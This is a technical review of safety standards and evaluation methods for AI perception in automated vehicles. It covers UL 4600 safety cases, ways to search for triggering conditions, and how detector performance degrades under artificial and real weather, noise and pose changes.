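More specific rules may follow. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a planned series of full International Standards. Part 1 covers definitions and Part 2 covers general requirements. Later parts could cover particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO has also been preparing a technical report on evaluation, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, since June 2026.

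### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition is the third, published in March 2023 (UL, 2023). The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already required a "claim-based safety case".

Such a case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the stop-sign detector, a developer might claim that the car's rate of failing to stop at stop signs in its area is acceptably low. The argument could be that the camera finds most signs, a map supplies the rest, and the two rarely fail together. The evidence might include the haze tests and a survey of the map's accuracy. An assessor can examine each step separately and may find, for example, that nobody has checked how often the map is out of date at roadworks.

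UL 4600 does not define pass/fail criteria for safety, set acceptable levels of risk or require a particular technology. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can work for the same company as the developers. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a principal contributor to the standard, describes the role in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judge its technical substance. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case or show it to anyone outside the company. Outsiders may therefore learn that a vehicle conforms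 without learning which conditions its developers considered.

### Prompt elements

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement followed by prompt elements for the developer to consider, which UL grades from mandatory to recommended. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, "We're trying to make sure you don't miss something that matters."

A prompt element can be a condition on the road or concern another part of a vehicle's life, such as maintenance. The scope includes biased training data and inaccurate simulation models. One of UL's examples of a situation within the scope is a fire where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses and burning debris are on the road, and injured people are hailing driverless cars to take them to hospital.

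UL 4600 requires the developer to consider every prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. The vehicle need not be able to drive through such a scene, and the developer can often make this argument by restricting the operational design domain (ODD).

UL 4600 gives developers a list that other people have compiled, which the search under ISO 21448 may not. An engineer who starts from the known limits of a camera might never think of fire hoses. However, because UL writes the same list for every manufacturer, it cannot include weaknesses peculiar to one company's network. UL calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add items relevant to their own vehicle and ODD. It describes the requirements overall as necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

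### Excluding snow

Under UL 4600, a developer who excludes a prompt element, for example by restricting the ODD, must also argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

UL illustrates this with a vehicle whose developer excludes snow. Unforecast snow may still begin to fall during a trip, so it remains in the safety case. The developer argues that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. Because a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard, the developer also has to show, with evidence, that snow is so rare in the area that the extra risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

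Suppose a company operates 500 cars in a warm city where unforecast snow stops the whole fleet once every five years, an average of 100 stops a year. If one stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, the company can expect one such collision every ten years, which may well be acceptable. But all 500 cars would stop on the same afternoon, possibly in front of ambulances, so the company would have to address that too. This safety argument applies only to that city, and the company would need a new one before expanding to a colder place.

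To stop in its lane, the car must notice that it is snowing and find the lane in conditions outside the ODD, for which its developers may have collected little training data. A developer who excludes snow from the ODD therefore still needs some evidence about how the network performs in it.

By the same reasoning, if the stop-sign detector's developers exclude fog above a certain density, they have to consider fog that thickens during a trip. In another of UL's examples, the developer uses a map to keep the vehicle off unpaved roads without lane markings, and must also argue that it will quickly identify roads that have temporarily lost their markings during repaving.

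### Brittle networks and UL 4600

Engineers call a network brittle if a slight change in its input can make it fail. Before UL 4600 existed, Koopman and Wagner used the word "brittle" for driving systems based on machine learning in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. They added that the requirements of such systems are implicit in the training data, so an engineer has no written rule to check a wrong answer against. They suggested, among other remedies, having conventional software monitor the system while it drives.

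UL 4600 covers inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data and the validation of machine-learning functions. A developer therefore has to deal with a network that fails in slight haze. But UL 4600 sets no performance criteria, so the developer decides how much haze to test and how many misses are tolerable, and then has to defend both decisions in the safety case.

UL released the December 2019 voting draft for personal use, and most of it is identical to the first edition, according to the record of the UL (2019) draft. The draft is a less reliable guide to the current rules on perception, because the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), contains revised requirements for sensors and object tracking.

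In slides on safety cases, Koopman (2024) raises the question of completeness directly: "What if the environment is unknowable in full?" Koopman also argues that a vehicle should not behave in ways that would justify a recall, even if its overall risk is lower than that of human drivers. The 2019 text of ISO 21448 contains a similar rule against systematic failures of a particular vehicle.

### The three documents compared

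| | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What must the developer identify?** | Potential triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies of the function | Insufficiencies of the AI system and its datasets, and the parts of the input space where requirements are not met | Everything relevant to the safety case, starting from non-exhaustive lists of prompt elements |
| **Who judges completeness?** | The developer, who must justify the coverage of the tests | The developer, in an assurance argument for the project | An independent assessor, who may work for the developer, audits the safety case; the developer's own experts judge its technical substance |
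| **What counts as acceptable risk?** | An acceptance criterion that the developer chooses, for example by comparison with existing vehicles | No level of its own; developers work from safety requirements set for the vehicle | No set level; the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable |
| **What about small changes in the input?** | ISO names a lack of robustness as a cause of hazardous behaviour but sets no limit | Developers can derive measurable robustness requirements, but choose the conditions and thresholds themselves | Misleading sensor data is in scope, but UL sets no pass/fail limit |

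## How do engineers search for triggering conditions?

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires developers to search for triggering conditions but lets them choose the method. They can work through checklists, reason from the physics of a sensor, let a computer combine conditions, or analyse recorded drives. They cannot easily measure how complete a search is, because nobody has the full set of conditions to compare it with.

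### Checklists from guidewords

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1970s. A group of experts divides a plant into parts and lists the parameters of each part, such as the pressure in a pipe. They combine every parameter with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". "More pressure" prompts them to ask what could raise the pressure and what would happen next.

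In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this technique to computer vision. They described vision as a flow of information in which light travels from a source through the air to an object and then to a camera, and an algorithm interprets the camera's signal. Anything that loses information along the way is a hazard. They divided this chain into seven parts with 52 parameters and used 17 guidewords, including new ones for position and timing. For example, combining "no" with an object's texture gives a blank surface. A stereo camera estimates distance by matching points between two pictures, and a blank surface gives it nothing to match.

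The group needed a year to work through the 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, so the final list had 947 entries. Six experts judged 289 of these relevant to stereo vision and looked for them in three widely used test datasets. They found 34 and 57 of them in two sets of indoor scenes, and 76, about a quarter, in a set of street scenes called KITTI. In the areas where the experts had marked these entries, six stereo algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high as in the images as a whole.

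These figures show how well the datasets cover the list, but the group had no way to measure how well the list covers conditions on the road. Zendel and colleagues did not consider the list final, and Murschitz (2018) reports in *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* that it had grown to about 1,500 entries. Some of the additions may be more detailed versions of old entries, but the group had evidently missed a good deal in its year of systematic work.

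HAZOP also assumes that a problem arises only when something deviates from the intended design, according to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). A pipe has an intended pressure, but nobody specifies which pixel patterns should count as a pedestrian, so "more" and "less" have no reference point inside the network. Defining a hazard as a loss of information can also lead experts to miss some failures. They will readily think of thick fog, but they are unlikely to list an image that looks clear to them and that the network gets wrong.

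Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapt the guidewords to cameras and machine learning in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They look for ways the vehicle's picture of its surroundings can differ significantly from reality, for instance when software treats an occupied stretch of road as free. They start from hazards that engineers have already identified for the whole vehicle and search for their causes in perception. They illustrate the method with a partial analysis of a lane-keeping system.

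*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) identifies the analysts' ability and the way they work together as decisive for the outcome of a HAZOP. Two competent teams could therefore list different triggering conditions for the same camera, and neither would know which ones it had missed.

### Reasoning from sensor physics

Carmakers in Japan start from the sensor instead. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) states that the combinations of natural phenomena and traffic are effectively infinite. But cameras depend on visible light, radar on radio waves and lidar on infrared light, and each kind of signal can go wrong in only a limited number of ways. Fog, mud on the sensor's cover and a dark-coloured car can all weaken the signal that returns to a lidar, so engineers can test how much weakening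 the system tolerates without having to think of every possible cause.

The association has drawn up a table for each type of sensor. The rows list causes, such as rain, car-wash wax, bird droppings or a slope, and the columns list physical effects. A symbol in each cell grades the effect as small, medium or large. An annex contains physical models of 11 of these effects, five for radar and three each for lidar and cameras, along with test scenarios derived from the models. The three camera effects are occlusion, loss of contrast and fine detail, and overexposure.

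ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for scenario-based testing of automated driving systems, includes the physics-based approach as a non-binding annex. The framework applies only to limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

The claim that disturbances are finite is convincing for the signal that leaves the sensor, but much weaker for what the network does with that signal. The Japanese camera table has a column headed "Not in learning data" for objects missing from the network's training, such as an electric scooter or an unfamiliar road sign. Engineers cannot use physics to divide this column into a finite number of cases, because nothing is physically wrong with a sharp, well-exposed picture of such an object.

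The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association also limits its evaluation to events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An event that nobody could foresee is excluded, even if a better system would have coped with it. The association recommends collecting such events and using them to improve the system later.

The association has checked part of its framework by comparing its traffic scenarios, such as another car cutting in, with accident records from Germany, the United States and Japan. A similar check of the perception tables would be difficult because, as the association notes, public driving data often don't record the causes of perception errors.

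### Ontologies

An ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. For example, it might record that rain is a kind of weather, that rain reduces a camera's contrast, that low contrast can hide a pedestrian and that a hidden pedestrian can lead to a failure to brake. A program can follow these links and report rain at a pedestrian crossing as a potential triggering condition.

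Wan (2025) built a tool of this kind for a master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz. The tool links driving scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and generates triggering conditions automatically. Wan's summary of the thesis does not report a measurement of completeness. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes a related scheme that crosses 21 driving behaviours with ODD conditions to produce families of test scenarios. It leaves a comparison with logs from real fleets to future work.

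An ontology makes the search more consistent. An engineer who has thought of rain on the motorway may forget it at a crossing, while the program applies it everywhere. But the program can only combine what someone has entered, so an ontology without electric scooters will never generate a scenario that contains one. The program can also generate far too many scenarios to test.

### Counting the combinations

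Suppose an ontology contains 12 environmental factors, such as rain, fog, glare and the colour of a pedestrian's clothing, each with four levels. The number of combinations is 4¹², or 16,777,216. If a simulator needs ten seconds for each combination, simulating them all takes more than five years.

Pairwise testing greatly reduces this number by requiring only that every level of each factor occur with every level of every other factor in at least one test. The 12 factors form 66 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 1,056 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, one per pair. At least 16 tests are needed, because each test covers only one of a pair's 16 combinations.

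Sixteen tests can cover every pair of levels for up to five factors, but not for 12. With only 16 tests, each pair of levels from any two factors occurs exactly once, so two tests can share a level on at most one factor. Each level occurs in four tests, so a given test shares its level of each factor with three others, and these three must be different for each factor. Twelve factors would therefore require 36 other tests, and there are only 15.

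Thirty-two tests are enough to cover every combination of levels for any two of the 12 factors. The factors are arranged in a grid of four rows and three columns. In the first 16 tests, all factors in a row share the same level, so the rows can be treated as four factors in a 16-test plan that covers every combination for any two rows. In the other 16 tests, all factors in a column share the same level, so the columns can be treated the same way. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so at least one half of the tests covers all their combinations. Software can find somewhat smaller plans, but this one uses only one in 524,288 of the possible tests.

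Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by assuming that a failure depends on no more than two factors. If a detector misses pedestrians only when rain, dusk and a dark coat coincide, a pairwise plan may never include that case. Three factors have 64 combinations of levels, and 32 tests can contain at most half of them. Developers can cover every combination of levels for any three factors with a larger plan, which is still small but needs at least 64 tests.

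A second assumption is harder to repair. Pairwise testing assumes that a harmful pair of levels always causes a failure, whatever the other factors are and whichever picture the tester uses. Like the assumption behind equivalence classes, this often holds for conventional software but not for neural networks. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of pictures taken in rain at dusk. Each pair occurs in two of the 32 tests on average, and the network would pass both 81% of the time. The tester would then mark rain at dusk as covered. A later section discusses whether such erratic failures defeat the idea of listing triggering conditions.

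The levels can also be misleading. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines models that turn camera images directly into driving decisions, and sets a separate limit on sensor noise for each driving scenario. A single limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. "Low noise" and "high noise" would therefore have to mean different things in different scenarios, and one entry for "sensor noise" is too coarse.

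Sahu and Carlan (2024) apply the same kind of coverage to test data in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*. They use k-projection coverage, which checks which combinations of labels, such as weather and lighting, a set of test images contains. With k equal to 2, it measures pairwise coverage. They used this and other metrics to enlarge the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. Both systems performed worse on the new sets, so the additions included harder cases. The metric can suggest combinations such as sun, snow and a rainbow, so engineers have to filter out those that are unlikely or too difficult to photograph.

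Real checklists are much longer than 12 factors. The 289 hazards for stereo vision form 41,616 pairs, but the KITTI test set has only 194 stereo image pairs. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns of a combinatorial explosion when testers try to cover the CV-HAZOP list.

### Searching in simulation

Unlike a pairwise plan, which fixes all the tests in advance, a search program uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. It might place a pedestrian at several random positions, measure how close the car comes to hitting them each time, and then try positions near the one with the worst result. Common methods include evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

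In October 2026, researchers at the University of York used AI agents for this search, as described in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026). One language model generates scenarios from a description of the environment, the system under test and its safety requirements. A second model critiques them, the first revises them, and a simulator runs each one 50 times. If the system under test fails often enough, the program prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise it prompts for ones unlike those already tried. The whole framework runs on a laptop.

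The tests used a simulated robot in a round room, not a road vehicle. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles, using a simple seven-beam lidar. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 scenarios from the agents with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the agents' scenarios.

This comparison probably overstates how well the agents searched. They generally chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for each, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. The random generators varied both numbers, so their rooms were emptier on average. A third generator that always placed the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, in random positions, would have shown how much of the difference came from crowding.

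The agents also covered less of the space than the random generators. They tended to place obstacles in patterns such as arcs and blocking lines, along eight main directions. Hodge and colleagues expected this because they wanted to target difficult cases. They recommend using agents and random generators together, and state that their framework has no absolute coverage metric.

To turn failures into triggering conditions, the researchers group the written descriptions of the worst scenarios. Two of these mention a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, so they record the cluster as a triggering condition. However, the language model that designed the scenes also wrote the descriptions, and one of the two scenarios is a revision of the other, with fewer obstacles near the start to make it easier. After the revision, collisions over the 50 runs fell from 144 to 89, but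 the number of runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15. The cluster alone does not explain these results, and engineers would have to vary it separately to find out what does.

The simulator also limits what a search can find. This one could vary only the layout of a room, without weather or camera images.

### Learning causes from recorded drives

Recorded data can reveal factors that no expert has listed. Adee (2023) looks for such factors with a causal Bayesian network in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis supervised partly at Bosch. The network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes.

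Adee's experts first drew a diagram of possible reasons for a lidar system to miss a vehicle, including occlusion, reflections, weather and vehicles partly outside the field of view. The probabilities then came from labelled recordings, and Adee displays them as maps of the area around the car. The system missed largely hidden vehicles much more often than fully visible ones. Rain made only a slight difference, which Adee attributes to the recordings containing only light rain. The experts asked for data from heavy rain before drawing a conclusion.

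The next step is to search for causes missing from the diagram. A statistical test flags scenes that would be very improbable if the diagram were right, on average 3.68% of the test scenes. Experts then suggest what might explain each one. In the test for missed vehicles, they could name a possible new condition in slightly more than half of the flagged scenes. Their suggestions included dense traffic and cars loaded on a trailer. They also included errors in the labels, which are a flaw in the data and not a triggering condition.

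Adee then added some of the suggestions to the diagram, one at a time, and counted the flagged scenes again:

| Suggested cause of missed vehicles | Change in flagged scenes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Driving context (highway or city) | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Activity of the other vehicle | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for driving context is inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from cities. Traffic density also affected occlusion, since cars hide one another in a traffic jam, so Adee recalculated the effect of occlusion to separate it from that of traffic.

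The method identified traffic density, a condition that seems obvious in hindsight but that lidar experts had left off their list. The method can also miss conditions. Experts could not explain nearly half of the scenes flagged for missed vehicles, and Adee points out that these may still contain an unknown condition. The test uses only a scene's labels, so it may not flag an otherwise ordinary scene in which the detector misses a vehicle because of an unlabeled detail. Adee lists the argument for completeness among the method's limitations.

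Accident records are another possible source, and *Advances On The Criticality Analysis For Automated Driving Systems* includes a search of a German accident database. But such records mostly describe human drivers' mistakes, so they are unlikely to contain the mistakes peculiar to a neural network.

### Is there a mature method?

In November 2025, Wan wrote that "no mature methodology exists" for identifying triggering conditions systematically. The work published in 2026 has partly filled this gap. The Japanese framework, now in its fourth version, comes closest to a mature method. A developer could already use its tables and models to analyse a radar or lidar signal, but it has no comparable procedure for identifying what a network has failed to learn.

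The newer tools are less developed. Hodge and colleagues call theirs a prototype, and none of the 2026 studies measured what share of a system's triggering conditions its method finds.

Developers also have to judge each condition after finding it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* proposes a statistical test of whether a lidar detector that meets its target under one condition also meets it under another. The test can show that the target is met or not met, but the result is "not determined" if the developer has too few independent samples from the new condition.

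## How sensitive are driving perception models to weather, noise and pose?

Once developers have listed fog or rain at dusk as a potential triggering condition, they have to measure how much accuracy their network loses in it. Real bad weather is rare and expensive to record, so most researchers add artificial fog, snow or noise to existing images and lidar scans.

### How a corruption benchmark works

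Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted a test that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classification. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the test images of three public datasets, including the street scenes of Cityscapes, so every clean image produces 75 corrupted ones. The corruptions form four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital changes such as JPEG compression. The networks train only on clean images because the aim is to measure how well they handle corruptions absent from their training data.

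Each corrupted version of the test set receives a score, the average precision, which Hawkins also uses for the stop-sign detector. The benchmark then compares these scores with the score on clean pictures:

rPC = mPC / P

P is the score on clean pictures. The mean performance under corruption, mPC, is the score averaged over the five severities of each corruption and then over the 15 corruptions. The relative performance under corruption, rPC, is mPC divided by P. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, scored 36.4 on clean Cityscapes pictures and 12.2 on average under corruption, so it kept about a third of its performance.

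Like low corruption sensitivity, a high ratio does not always mean a better detector. Michaelis and colleagues also trained the network on street pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which makes it rely less on texture. The network kept 51.5% of its performance under corruption when trained on repainted pictures alone, and 47.4% when trained on a mixture of original and repainted pictures. But the network trained on the mixture scored higher under corruption, 17.2 against 14.7, because its score on clean pictures was higher.

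The severities also have no common unit, and how much an image visibly changes is a poor guide to how much performance drops. Fog alters nearly every pixel but preserves local structure, while impulse noise alters only a few pixels and does far more damage. In *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial pictures, artificial smoke and dust hazes reduce contrast almost equally at the highest severity, yet the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in one and 6% in the other.

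### Failures that an average conceals

The formula gives every corruption the same weight, however common it is on the road, and combines all images into one number. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in light fog and 30 in thicker fog. In the thicker fog it may have missed the same 20 and ten more, or found those 20 and missed 30 others. The averages would be the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to follow each pedestrian from one severity to the next to tell them apart.

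*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested several person detectors on individual pictures altered in common ways. Koopman, who later helped write UL 4600, was a co-author. It also added more realistic versions of haze and defocus, which use the distance of each part of the scene, calculated from a stereo camera, so that distant objects become hazier than near ones. In some cases, performance collapsed after changes that a person could barely perceive.

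One figure in *Putting image manipulations in context* shows the pictures in which moderate blur or haze most changed the result for a network called MS-CNN. For the network to still detect the person in these pictures, an engineer would have to lower the score threshold until false detections became 1,000 to 100,000 times as frequent. If the original threshold produced one false detection per 1,000 pictures, the new one would produce between one and 100 per picture, too many for a car to drive with. The figure shows only the worst cases, so it doesn't indicate how common they are.

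### Early results for cameras

Michaelis and colleagues found large performance losses in every detector they tested. Faster R-CNN kept about 60% of its performance on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple pictures, and 50% on COCO, a larger set of everyday scenes. It did worst on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. A more powerful network for processing the picture helped, but more elaborate software for turning its output into boxes made little difference.

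In 2020 Kamann and Rother, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, extended the method to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. They used 19 corruptions and almost 400,000 pictures. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over the classes. One of their strongest networks had these results on Cityscapes:

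| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 78.6 |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 |
| Fog | 64.1 |
| Realistic camera noise | 50.2 |
| Snow | 18.8 |
| Simple (Gaussian) noise | 14.9 |

The noise figures cover only the three mildest severities. The simple noise affects the whole picture equally, while the realistic noise is stronger in dark areas, as in a real camera. The two may differ in strength, but the gap between 50.2 and 14.9 suggests that testing with simple noise could overstate the danger considerably.

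Kamann and Rother also replaced one part of this network with an alternative that an automatic search had optimised for clean images. The clean score rose slightly, from 78.6 to 78.8, but the score under Gaussian noise fell from 14.9 to 7.3, so a developer who compared only clean scores would have chosen the version that was less robust to this noise.

### Lidar, fused sensors and pose

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) creates corrupted versions of KITTI and nuScenes, two driving datasets with both camera and lidar data. Its 27 corruptions include several that only a vehicle would meet. One adds small errors to the vehicle motion data used to correct lidar scans. This correction is needed because a lidar measures its points one after another while the car moves, so software shifts them to where they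 would have been at a single moment.

Camera-only detectors degraded most. In artificial snow on the corrupted nuScenes, BEVFormer's score fell from 41.65 to 5.73. Detectors that fuse camera and lidar generally degraded less, especially when only one sensor was affected. On the corrupted KITTI, however, snow affected both sensors, and the camera made the result worse. The fused detector Focals Conv fell from 85.88 to 34.77, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN fell from 84.39 to 52.35.

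The results also depend on the training data. The lidar detector PointPillars lost more than half its score in simulated snow on KITTI but less than 1% on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues attribute the general resilience on nuScenes to its training data, which includes bad weather such as rain. They also used different snow simulators for the two datasets, which may account for part of the difference.

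The pose test rotated objects in the scene, changing both the lidar points and the matching patch of the camera image. This also imitates a change in viewing direction. PV-RCNN lost about 5% of its score on KITTI, and so did the fused detector BEVFusion on nuScenes. BEVFormer, which doesn't use lidar, lost 18%. Shearing objects, which distorts their shape, lowered PV-RCNN's score by 43%.

Cars may therefore be fairly easy to recognise from an unusual angle, at least with lidar, but this does not show whether the same is true of people. The KITTI figures are for cars, and rotating a pedestrian's points as a block does not simulate a person kneeling or lying on the road.

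### Fused detectors in 2026

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, tested a new fused detector, RoboDistill, on the same benchmarks. Its camera part builds on SAM, a large network that other researchers trained on 11 million images. The table compares RoboDistill with three older detectors from Dong and colleagues. The scores are mean average precision on the corrupted nuScenes, averaged over the five severities.

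| Condition | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (fused) | RoboDistill (fused, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.65 | 59.28 | 68.45 | 70.52 |
| Snow | 5.73 | 55.90 | 62.84 | 69.00 |
| Fog | 32.76 | 43.78 | 54.10 | 68.00 |
| Gaussian noise in the camera | 15.04 | – | 64.44 | 67.90 |
| Rotated objects | 33.97 | 54.68 | 65.13 | 66.90 |
| Lidar loses part of its field of view | – | 20.84 | 27.17 | 47.34 |
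| Errors in motion correction | – | 11.02 | 27.57 | 48.34 |

RoboDistill loses only 2% in snow and 4% in fog, but Song and colleagues had first trained its camera network to restore driving pictures to which they had applied the benchmark's own types of corruption. Michaelis and colleagues had ruled out this kind of training because the network then no longer faces anything new. In artificial rain on KITTI, the detector scored 86.81 with this preparation and 56.76 with the ordinary version of SAM, though some of the gain may have come from the network becoming familiar with driving scenes. These results show that developers can train a network to handle a corruption they have identified, but they are weaker evidence about corruptions developers have not identified.

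RoboDistill's score still drops by about a third when the lidar loses part of its field of view or the motion correction is slightly wrong. It scores 47.34 and 48.34 in these tests, below the 53.27 that its camera branch achieves alone on clean data. The camera images are intact in both tests, so the system would have done better by ignoring the lidar. A second sensor is therefore a reliable safeguard only if the software can detect when that sensor is wrong.

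Camera networks may also have improved in mild conditions. According to *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), light artificial fog has only a minor effect on two segmentation networks. In 2019, Faster R-CNN's performance fell by 17% to 31% in fog of apparently the same density, though on a different task.

### How well does artificial weather match real weather?

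Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images and tested them on 3,134 images from another dataset, taken in real fog, rain or snow, or at night. Every condition reduced performance, and night was the worst, with losses of up to 62.9%. DETR, the least robust of the five, kept about 69% of its score on average across the four conditions.

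Cars were relatively stable and buses were the most sensitive, but the foggy pictures contain only 23 buses, so missing one more lowers the detection rate by more than four percentage points. The clear and bad-weather pictures also come from different datasets. Dong and colleagues warn that such datasets usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of weather from the effect of location.

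Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measure the loss in missed objects. They chose a score threshold at which a current detector, YOLOv8x, would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36% at night. Lowering the threshold could bring the rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per picture. Real bad-weather test sets are also small. One that Taylor and colleagues used, which covers fog, rain, snow and sand, has 1,027 pictures.

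Performance therefore falls in both artificial and real weather, but the size of the loss can differ greatly. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN kept about a third of its performance under artificial corruptions on Cityscapes. On real pictures from another dataset, after training only on clear-weather or daytime pictures, it kept 99% in rain, 85% in snow and 72% at night. Many of the "rainy" pictures showed little more than a wet road.

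Improvements on artificial corruptions carry over only partly to real conditions. Adding repainted pictures to the training set raised the share of performance that the network kept from 33% to 47% on artificial corruptions, but only from 85% to 87% in real snow and from 72% to 75% at night. Dong and colleagues found that results in their simulated weather were consistent with real data, but acknowledge that a gap remains, partly because real conditions often coincide. For example, a car may meet bad weather and an unusual object at the same moment.

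Artificial weather can also be too mild. In the fog that Michaelis and colleagues used, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−βd), where d is the distance in metres and β measures the fog's density. At the highest density, β = 0.02, 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera, and meteorological visibility is about 150 metres. Real fog can be much thicker. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports that the DENSE dataset contains recordings from northern Europe with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, along with 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. A detector that passes the artificial test has therefore not necessarily been tested in the fog where drivers most need help.

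### Steady loss

In most benchmarks, the average score falls gradually as conditions worsen. Faster R-CNN kept 83%, 69% and 51% of its performance at the three fog densities that Michaelis and colleagues used. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average precision of four recent detectors (YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) on everyday pictures also fell steadily with severity under most corruptions.

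*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested how well five networks detected a stop sign as a simulated car approached it at 30 miles per hour. The study varied cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun, each at three levels, and combined them with four degrees of obstruction of the sign, making 972 scenarios. It added 1,056 more with finer or more extreme settings. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. For YOLOv8, the network covered in detail, average confidence fell steadily as fog increased at every degree of obstruction.

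Steady loss of performance is the easiest to manage, because an engineer can measure the curve and choose the fog density at which the car should slow down or stop. But these curves are averages, so they would look smooth even if the model lost and then regained individual objects.

### Abrupt loss

A small drop in an object's confidence score can take it below the detector's threshold, and the detector then no longer reports it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) demonstrates this with a detector that looks for drones in the sky. As artificial fog thickened, the detector missed more drones because their scores fell below the threshold, but its boxes around the drones it still found stayed about as accurate.

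Most of the loss occurred in light to moderate fog. In a control test with uniform fog, the score fell from 0.492 at the lowest density to 0.114 at the highest, with the steepest losses at low densities. A straight line drawn between results for clear air and thick fog would therefore have greatly overestimated performance in moderate fog. The average score falls steeply but not all at once, whereas the model loses any single drone suddenly. The same could happen with road users, although most are much larger and more complex targets than a drone against the sky.

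Vassilev and colleagues observed a sudden change in the other direction. They averaged the confidence of the five networks, counting any value below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needed to stop on a dry road. In one scenario with daytime rain and an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average was about 0.05 at that distance. It then rose in steps and passed 0.75 when the car was 11 to 12 metres from the sign. The steps come partly from the method, because the average jumps whenever one more network recognises the sign.

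The test was also lenient in rain because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance throughout. By their formula, a car with a one-second reaction time needs about 51 metres on wet asphalt.

### Erratic failure

The evidence for erratic failure comes mainly from individual cases. Pezzementi and colleagues found cases in which a detector stopped detecting a person after barely visible changes. In the stop-sign experiment, the networks' confidence sometimes rose and then fell as the car approached, even though the sign was getting larger in the image.

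In one night-time scenario with heavy rain and the ambulance, the average confidence reached about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 three metres later and passed 0.75 a metre after that. In another scenario, with fog, extreme rain and a tree in front of the sign, the average rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then fell well below it and fluctuated until the car was about eight metres away.

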